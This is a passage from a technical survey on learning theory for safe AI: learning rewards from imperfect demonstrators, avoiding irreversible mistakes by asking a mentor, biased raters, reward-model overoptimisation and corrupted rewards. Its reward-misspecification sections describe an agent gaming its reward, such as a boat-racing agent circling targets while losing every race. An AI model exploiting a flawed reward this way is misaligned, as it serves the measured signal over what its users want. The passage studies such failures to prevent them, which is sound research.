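A weaker assumption is a limit on how much reward a person's mistakes lose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit, and keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. With Z = 50 and α = 20%, a limit below 0.004 guarantees that the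 set shrinks. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards of all pairs add up to 1.

None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal. If a demonstrator's true loss is close to their declared limit, the learner can discard any wrong reward that makes their behaviour look even slightly worse, because their loss under that reward exceeds the limit. With enough varied demonstrators, the learner recovers the same set of rewards as it would from a perfect expert. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where methods based on noisy rationality or on rankings keep a constant error while theirs becomes arbitrarily accurate. However, the declared limits must come from a source other than the behaviour, and a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. A reward that is equal for all actions in all states always stays in the set.

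CATY-IRL can also use such limits. If the expert's loss is known to lie between L and U, the algorithm measures how far the expert's loss under a candidate reward falls outside that range. The number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as for a perfect expert. A lower limit above zero excludes the zero reward, because every policy has zero loss under it.

Other kinds of feedback can provide information that demonstrations leave out. The expert who ate the muffin never showed a preference between cake and soup, but a single reliable comparison would show which of the two rewards is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to comparisons, because answering a question is a kind of behaviour. Someone with the opposite preferences who always answered wrongly would give the same answers, so the learner has to assume that people's answers are roughly sincere. That assumption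 is easier to accept than a full theory of human error, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and the call alone doesn't show which. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If she estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is low, she wants to lose. Using this method on a real person would require knowing which brain processes represent the cards, Bob and winning.

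## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

Most of the algorithms so far learn what an action does by taking it, which works only if the agent can recover from the result. Suppose the email assistant must choose between two unlabelled settings before it can start work. One permanently removes all spam, and every later message is then worth 1 point. The other permanently deletes the mailbox, and the assistant never earns another point.

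Theorists call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, point out that if the two settings are equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have expected regret below T/2 over T steps, even if it knows everything else about the problem. The algorithm learns which setting was the good one from its first observation, after the choice is already final.

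An agent that starts in the best state can still make a mistake it cannot undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action a earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and action b leads permanently to a state where the agent earns nothing. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent begins with action a with probability q, its expected loss over T steps is about (1−q)T points in the first world and qT in the second. In at least one of the worlds, it therefore loses at least about half of the available points in expectation.

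### How standard guarantees treat ruin

Under the sample complexity of exploration, the agent is measured only against the best it could do from its current state, so deleting the mailbox counts as at most one bad step. An assistant that picks a setting by flipping a coin therefore easily meets the PAC-MDP standard on this problem, although its expected regret is T/2. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a well-known flaw, citing Kakade's thesis, and gives it as one reason theorists usually assume that traps don't exist.

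Asymptotic optimality has the same loophole. It requires the agent's value to approach the best value possible from its current position, in every computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". They also prove that an agent with the strong form of this guarantee will, with probability 1, eventually cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. Because that event can be the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

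The reason is that the agent can never finish exploring. In some computable environments, an action that has always failed starts to produce reward very late, so the agent has to keep trying everything. If a dangerous action destroys it one time in 1,000, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.005%. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a course could stop exploring.

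Regret bounds usually assume that there are no traps. In an ergodic MDP, every policy can take the agent from any state to any other, and in a communicating MDP, at least one policy can do so for each pair of states. An agent that makes a mistake then loses roughly the reward it misses on the way back. This is about 10 points if the diameter D is 10, but in Heaven or Hell D is infinite. Episodic bounds assume that somebody returns the agent to the start after H steps, so it loses at most H points in one ruined episode.

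Some analyses divide a single run into episodes without a real reset. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the state its earlier behaviour left it in, so the regret again leaves out the lasting loss from entering a trap. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Survival as a product

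The assistant could avoid the wrong setting if it asked somebody who knew which was which. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what they would do. In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks. Let μ_t be the probability that its action avoids a catastrophe in that round, if none has happened before. Then

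probability of surviving the run = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

and regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

A low average risk is not enough when the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product of the chances in each round. To survive 10,000 messages with 99% probability, the assistant must keep its average risk to about one in a million per message. A typical regret bound would allow an average loss of 1/√T, which is 1% here, and at that risk the assistant's probability of survival would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes μ_t, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

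The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answer for one input to other inputs. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor would take for input x′, the chance of survival differs by at most L·‖x − x′‖ from what it would be with the mentor's action for x.

This assumption is not enough by itself. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections and picks the safe action in each section independently. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle.

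Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million messages, two actions and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the assistant has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 messages. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the assistant's chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000. Asking once in every section would solve this problem, but the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions. It must grow more slowly than the number of messages, because with a million sections each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the assistant would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

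### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The mentor's answers in that proof follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. The result holds, for example, if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in small regions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions. The inputs can be arbitrary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits a learner's mistakes even against an adversary.

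Suppose each message has a sensitivity between 0 and 1, and the mentor sends a reply whenever it is below some threshold. This class has a VC dimension of 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Propose: keep a weight for each candidate policy, draw one at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends. This is a standard method called Hedge.
2. Compare: in a list of earlier answers, find the most similar case in which the mentor took that same action.
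3. Ask or act: if even that case is too far away, ask the mentor, do as they say and add the case to the list. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. Check: in a small random share of rounds, ask anyway, and reduce the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.

If the mentor's threshold is 0.6, the assistant may wrongly send a reply to a message with sensitivity 0.601, but only if the mentor has sent a reply in a very similar case. If that case had sensitivity 0.599, the mistake adds at most 0.002·L to the risk. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, the comparison limits the damage from each, and the product of these two limits approaches zero.

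Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one-dimensional inputs (n = 1) and a million messages (T = 10^6), and leaving out constants, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions.

### From survival to reward

An assistant can survive without ever doing anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to earning reward in MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets, where mistakes may be irreversible. They define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Comparing them from the agent's current state would miss this loss, because the mentor couldn't escape hell either.

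Their proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions. The figures below are for one-dimensional states, two actions and a million steps, and omit constants and logarithms.

1. From constant feedback to occasional questions: the agent asks in a random 3.2% of steps, about 31,600 in all, and learns only from those answers. The number of mistakes is then at most about 1/0.032 times what it would be with an answer at every step, or about 32.
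2. From few mistakes to little danger: the agent also asks whenever the most similar case with the same action is more than 0.001 away. This takes about 2,000 more questions. Each of the 32 mistakes now adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of 0.032.
3. From little danger to high reward: if similar states lead to similar next states, the same argument limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. At any step, the probabilities of being in a given set of states differ by at most about 0.032, so the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the possible reward.

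In general, both regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. Both therefore become negligible relative to T, but extremely slowly when a state has many dimensions:

| Dimensions (n) | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

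The exponent is so high because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause, since Plaut and colleagues report the same exponent in a 2012 regret bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko for infinite-state problems in which every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a list of policies that approximates the whole class.

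The agent learns only to do what the mentor would do and does not use rewards, so it is not guaranteed to do better than a mediocre mentor.

### Learning to do better than the mentor

Kosoy's agent can do better than its human advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It chooses policies by posterior sampling, but before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If not, it delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from what they do.

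Suppose the advisor usually leaves messages alone and occasionally drafts a reply, but never deletes anything. The assistant can learn that drafts are safe and then write them far more often than the advisor does. In an ordinary bandit, where nothing is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

In Kosoy's result, total regret grows as the discount horizon to the power of 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as its fourth root. For a discount horizon of 10,000 steps, those powers alone would give a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations, but the full regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2). If there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the advisor acts optimally 10% of the time, each recoverable mistake loses about nine points, and the unspecified constant is set to 1, the bound is informative only for horizons above 460 million steps.

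In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) use a different kind of help. Their agent can request a roll-out, a trial run of a policy that it specifies. For example, an assistant might ask for a setting to be tested on a copy of the mailbox. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the agent can then achieve regret of order √T with only about log T trial steps. However, the bounds also depend on how harmful an irreversible action can be, and Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case both regret and the number of trial steps grow in proportion to T.

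### Pessimism about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the environment. It may depend on the entire past, and the true model only needs to be in the agent's countable set of models with positive prior probability. The agent collects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It asks the mentor to act when the mentor would do much better under a randomly drawn model, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

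This agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid. For any event E, such as the deletion of the mailbox, the agent's set contains the true model and a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two until E happens. If β is high enough to include the second model, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

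The probability that this protection fails is at most (1−β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is 0.001, keeping this bound at 1% requires β = 0.99999. The theorem covers harmless events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic assistant may also let the mentor write its first reply in French. The agent still does more than imitate the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between two familiar actions, and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to take that one more often.

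In the long run, the agent's value is at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. But this result compares the agent and mentor from the agent's current position, so it has the same loophole as PAC-MDP. Protection from ruin comes from the separate theorem about new events. There is also no bound on how long any of this takes. Cohen and colleagues give similar long-run guarantees for an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple environment with traps, an approximate version outperformed both its weak mentor and asymptotically optimal agents.

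| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Learnable mentor policy, known similarity | Nearly the mentor's reward, few questions in the long run | Questions grow steeply with dimension |
| Kosoy | Finitely many hypotheses, advisor who avoids traps | Nearly optimal reward for long horizons | Beliefs about every hypothesis |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states, trial runs on request | √T regret with log T trial steps in many MDPs | Linear regret in the worst case |
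| Cohen and Hutter | True model among countably many | Probably no new events, mentor's value in the limit | Intractable except for very simple sets of models |

### A competent mentor

A guarantee that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor is only as good as the mentor. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake on average once in 10,000 messages, their chance of getting through 10,000 messages without one is 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better to avoid it altogether.

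Kosoy's condition is stricter, because the advisor must have no chance of entering a trap. If a real advisor makes one mistake, the agent discards every hypothesis under which that action was impossible, possibly including the true description of the environment.

The kind of help the agent gets also matters. In all the methods in the table except Maillard and colleagues', the mentor chooses an action. Other systems rely on a person to watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

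A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argue that a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. They replace the mentor with a safe option of doing nothing, which always earns 0 and provides no information. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one kind of input where acting is beneficial, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

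An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution can't help if every input is far from the familiar case. If every input is at distance T, acting once may lose about LT points, while never acting may forgo 1 point in each of T rounds. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, which is larger for longer runs, and stops acting in parts of that region where acting has proved harmful. Regret then grows more slowly than T for independent inputs from any fixed distribution, though the bound again grows exponentially with dimension. The method also requires inaction to be safe, which it usually is when an agent is answering an email but not when it is driving a car on a motorway.

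### A usable measure of similarity

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs to know only the exact distance to the most similar earlier case, not L or how the states are encoded. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

Local generalization can also fail for a natural encoding. Two emails may have the same text, but one goes to a colleague and the other to a whole mailing list. If distance depends mostly on the text, the assistant will treat permission to send the first as permission to send the second. A better encoding would put them far apart, but designing one requires knowing which differences matter. The agent still needs some assumption like local generalization. If any deviation from the mentor's action were fatal, it would have to learn without a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible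 even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, November 2026) shows how a classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs without measuring distance. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution and others from an adversary, and the learner never finds out which are which. It may abstain, which counts as an error only on inputs from the fixed distribution. The learner uses pairs of rules called brackets. One rule might put the sensitivity threshold at 0.58 and the other at 0.62. The learner answers when the two rules agree and abstains when they don't. It picks brackets whose rules disagreed on very few earlier inputs, so a new input between the two thresholds is unusual by definition.

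For a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows 10,000 needless abstentions and 10,000 more errors than the best rule in the class. Montasser also cites proofs that for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, any algorithm must make on the order of √T errors or √T needless abstentions, here 1,000, even if some rule in the class is always right. That is far too many errors if a single one could be fatal. The learner also finds out the correct answer only after responding.

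### An answer before the action

A mentor can prevent a disaster only if they answer before the agent acts. In Plaut and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the agent asks 33,600 questions over a million messages, but it waits for an answer only to the 2,000 or so that are about unfamiliar cases. The rest are random checks, and the agent acts without waiting for the answers. An assistant that handles 100 messages a day would take 27 years to reach a million. It would ask about three questions a day and wait for an answer about once every five days. With more dimensions, far more of the questions are about unfamiliar cases.

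In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person helps the agent after it makes a mistake. If a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach, for example, a person resets the scene. The agent doesn't know in advance which states are irreversible, but it can ask for labels that identify them. Help after a mistake works in a laboratory, where someone can reset the scene in a few minutes. It doesn't work for an assistant that has already sent a confidential email. The assistant would have needed to hold the draft until the user replied.

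## When the model of the human or the world is wrong

Even a timely answer from a user can mislead an assistant that has the wrong model of the user. Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability. For human comparisons, this means that the learner's hypotheses include the user's true reward function, and that people choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from that reward. If either condition fails, more data brings the learner closer to the best-fitting hypothesis, which may be far from what the user wants.

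### Precise estimates of the wrong reward

Suppose the email assistant can send a concise draft or a long one, and the concise draft is worth 1 point more to the user. A paid rater judges the drafts on the user's behalf but favors length, in effect adding 1.5 points to the long one. The user would pick the concise draft 73% of the time, but the rater picks it only 38% of the time. If a learner treats the rater's choices as the user's, its estimate of the concise draft's advantage converges to −0.5 instead of 1.

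| Comparisons | Typical random error | Chance that most of them favour the concise draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | below one in a trillion |

More data from the rater therefore makes the right conclusion less likely. After 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to −0.37, far from the true value. A hundred comparisons by the user would give an estimate of about 1, with a typical error of 0.23, which is more accurate than the estimate from a million comparisons by the rater.

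Testing the reward model on new comparisons doesn't reveal the problem if the same rater makes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still fail systematically on some prompts or for a minority of raters. Adding a length bias to the model of the rater isn't enough either, because you can't tell a bias from a real preference from the rater's choices alone, as with the irrational agents discussed earlier.

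### Several imperfect raters

A developer might hope that several raters would correct each other. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how far this can work. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let p*_k be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory in episode k, and p^m_k the probability that source m does. The imperfection ω is a limit on each source's total deviation:

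Σ |p^m_k − p*_k| ≤ ω

Regret is the loss in the agent's probability of winning the ideal judge's comparison. If the agent already knows how its environment works, its regret is of order

√(K/M) + ω

leaving out logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee a lower order than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. The second term is as large if the sources are off by half a percentage point per episode on average. If they are off by more than that, extra sources hardly help in the worst case, because they may all share the same bias. The average loss vanishes only if the average deviation does. The rater who likes length is off by 35 percentage points on the pair of drafts above. If every episode involved such a pair, ω would be about 3,500 and the bound would allow an average loss of 0.35 per episode, however long the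 run.

An example shows why ω is unavoidable. Suppose the assistant can reply in two ways. In world one, the ideal judge prefers the first way to the reference 55% of the time and the second way 50% of the time. In world two, the figures are swapped. In both worlds, every source answers by flipping a fair coin. The sources are off by at most 0.05 per episode, so ω = 500 is enough for 10,000 episodes. The assistant can't tell from their answers which world it is in, so in at least one world it loses at least 250 on average.

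Ignoring the imperfection can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic algorithm that pools all the answers as if they were only noisy has regret of order ω√K. For K = 10,000 and ω = 50, that is 5,000 instead of about 100. The pooled estimate depends heavily on answers to unfamiliar questions, so a small bias in those answers can shift it a lot. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward functions disagree strongly. It requires an upper bound on ω in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the true value is higher.

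If the agent also has to learn how its environment works, the bound gains a term of order √K that extra sources can't reduce, because they all judge the same trajectories. Shi and colleagues also assume a single ideal judge, so they treat disagreement between users who want different things as imperfection.

### A small average error and a bad policy

A reward model can also have almost no error on average and still lead to a bad policy. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues called this an error-regret mismatch.

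Suppose the reference policy picks at random among 1,000 drafts. The true reward is 0.4 for 500 of them, 0.6 for 499 and 0 for the last, which is extremely long. The reward model is exactly right about the first 999 but gives the last a reward of 1. Its average error is 0.001, and it misranks only the 0.2% of pairs that contain the long draft. The developer now optimises the estimated reward, with a penalty β for moving away from the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy gives these results:

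| Penalty β | Estimated reward | True reward | Probability of the long draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 8.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 85% |

As the penalty weakens, the estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in many environments when an agent optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. Without any penalty, the policy in the example always sends the long draft. This makes it 1,000 times as likely to send that draft as the reference policy is, and the average error is 1,000 times as large.

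*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage using the same two quantities, the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that data. A small error is harmless only if the coefficient is also small. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore analyses a prediction error that gives more weight to mistakes on outputs the optimised policy is likely to produce.

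Another response is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help with answers that nobody has compared, so the developer needs to collect new comparisons or treat those answers pessimistically. It also doesn't remove a rater's bias, because the reweighted comparisons are still biased.

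### Corrupted rewards

Sometimes the reward signal itself is faulty. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score by going round in circles and hitting the same targets while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such cases as an MDP in which a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes, and measures regret in true reward.

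If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. This is because any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way. If it earns 0.8 per step in one world, it earns 0.2 in the other. When the best policy earns 1 per step in each, the agent's regret averages 0.5 per step over the two worlds, so its regret is at least 0.5 per step in one of them.

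Limiting the corruption doesn't help much by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with no traps, many high-reward states and at most two corrupt states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 0.99 points per step forever, and so can one that knows about the possible corruption and tries to maximise true reward. Each agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt reading.

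Richer feedback can supply that evidence. For example, a person in a laboratory might evaluate a recording of something the agent did elsewhere. Suppose at most q states distort what the agent observes. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, observations from five different states are enough, because at most two are wrong and the other three agree. Average regret then falls to zero in the long run. The proof relies on random exploration and bounds the learning time by 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps, where D is the diameter. For 100 states, ten actions and a diameter of 10, that is 4 × 10²⁷ steps, so the bound does not show that learning is practical.

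This remedy works for faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor. But the rater who favors length gives the same biased answer wherever the assistant asks, so all five observations would give the same wrong value.

If richer feedback isn't available, an agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold. In the example with 1,000 drafts, picking at random among those with an estimate of at least 0.6 gives an average true reward of 0.599, whereas picking the highest estimate gives 0. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the agent's average regret to at most about 0.06. But the bound requires that high-reward states are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

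### People who are still learning what they like

The Bradley–Terry model treats a person's choices as noisy signs of a fixed preference. But a user who has never had an email assistant may not know yet whether they like summaries. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot can help someone in this position. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards they have received so far.
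2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it was and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

Helping is easy if the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes. The robot can pull the arm they have suggested most often. If the person suggests the better of two arms 60% of the time and the gap in reward is 0.2, the robot's total expected regret stays below 10, however long it runs. An ordinary bandit algorithm's regret would keep growing logarithmically.

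The same rule can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose the user knows how much they like drafts, tries one summary that happens to be poor, and from then on suggests whichever has been better so far. They will keep suggesting drafts and the robot will keep sending them, so neither finds out that summaries are better. A robot can avoid this by trying every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pulling the arm the person suggests most. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret then falls to zero, as long as the person suggests the arm with the highest average to date more often than any other arm.

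A person who learns better is not necessarily easier for a robot to help. Under the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", a person repeats an arm after a good result and switches after a bad one. Someone who follows this rule and likes 90% of summaries and 70% of drafts would choose drafts a quarter of the time forever. But each arm the person suggests reveals whether the last result was good, so a robot that knows the rule can reconstruct every reward and do as well as the best bandit algorithm.

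If the robot is to have at most a probability f of picking a wrong arm, the person's suggestions must provide at least (1−f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. For 1,024 arms and f = 10%, they must provide at least 8 bits.

To test these ideas, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to help simulated people play a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. The table shows how much the network's help changed the total reward, depending on its assumption about the person.

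| How the person learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence limits with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, a robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked was worse than no robot. A wrong model of learning could also do harm, but a robot trained to help the first type of person improved results for all four types. Across a range of learning rules, people whose first five choices contained more information about the best arm had lower regret with help (correlation −0.82).

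The simulated people follow simple rules, which Chan and colleagues call a major limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds people who are too averse to risk. Its robot can see the rewards and uses a model of this bias to make more rational choices.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Adding biases and learning rules to the model of the user can't make it complete, because the user may also learn to predict the assistant. The assistant's model of the user would then have to include the user's model of the assistant, and so on. Game theorists call a related difficulty the grain of truth problem. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may itself fall outside that class, so two learners that use such strategies, each assuming the other's is in the class, can't both be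 right.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses this problem by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single distribution. The true hypothesis stays fixed, but in each round an adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. The value of an arm is the lowest expected reward over its set. The benchmark V* is the highest such value, and regret over T rounds is TV* minus the agent's expected total reward.

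For example, the true hypothesis might be that the user keeps between 60% and 80% of summaries and between 50% and 95% of drafts, depending on things the assistant can't model. V* is then 0.6, the rate that summaries guarantee. An assistant that doesn't know these ranges must learn to get an average reward of at least about 0.6 per message. An assistant that averages 0.6 has no regret even if the user would have kept 95% of drafts, so this benchmark is easier to meet than the usual one. But the guarantee holds however the rates vary within their ranges. The worst case includes only what the true hypothesis allows, so the assistant doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable disaster.

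Kosoy and Pathak study a linear version in which arms and outcomes are points in two balls. Each hypothesis sets some linear constraints on an arm's average outcome and leaves the rest to the adversary. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of the arm-outcome combinations it has found possible. It acts optimistically, giving little weight to the danger of outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays one arm repeatedly until the average outcome is clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the agent needs only about log T of them.

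The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Choosing an arm means maximising a minimum, which is often hard to compute, but here Kosoy and Pathak can turn it into a quadratic problem solvable in polynomial time.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a generalised triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. No polynomial-time algorithm can then solve it unless P = NP. The first case matters in practice because the possible probabilities of "kept", "edited" and "discarded" form a triangle, and more categories give a higher-dimensional simplex. In all three cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that arm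 is easy but learning is still hard.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Robust bandits are part of a larger research programme that Vanessa Kosoy set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its goal is a general mathematical theory of agents, which Kosoy considers necessary for AI alignment. If researchers can prove that a design is aligned within some model, the remaining question is whether the model's assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Sample complexity matters because anyone who expects an AI to learn human values must check that it will have enough information to do so in a practical amount of time.

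The agenda lists wrong models among its main problems, along with irreversible mistakes. Besides incomplete hypotheses, it discusses a more conventional approach, in which the goal is regret of the form

(a term that grows more slowly than T) + (distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis) · T

If that distance is 0.01, the agent may lose 0.01 points per step forever. The bound for imperfect raters has the same form, with a constant average deviation leading to a permanent loss. A world can also be simple to describe and still take very long to learn. A 40-bit password takes about a trillion steps to guess, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that a good regret bound can't depend only on the length of a world's description and the time it takes to get around in it.

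One objection is that researchers could learn more by studying existing systems. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asks why they shouldn't collect data first and then build theories to fit it. Kosoy answers that a trend can't reliably predict what happens after an abrupt change or a switch to new algorithms. Kosoy wants both theory and experiments, but thinks theory has fallen behind.

A more serious objection is that the theory doesn't describe trained neural networks. Kosoy agrees that nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works. Some theorems show that learning can be infeasible even when a network could represent the right answer exactly, yet networks often succeed on real problems. Kosoy infers that real data have helpful properties that theorists haven't described. The agenda could still be useful in combination with a future theory of deep learning, as a source of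 new algorithms, or by analogy, as the theory of simple Q-learning informed deep Q-learning. There is also some evidence that bounds can describe trained networks, since the effective horizon predicted fairly well how long PPO would take to learn.

Other research applies learning theory directly to trained networks. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* focuses on how training shapes the way a model generalises, and lists a misspecified reward among the possible causes of failure.

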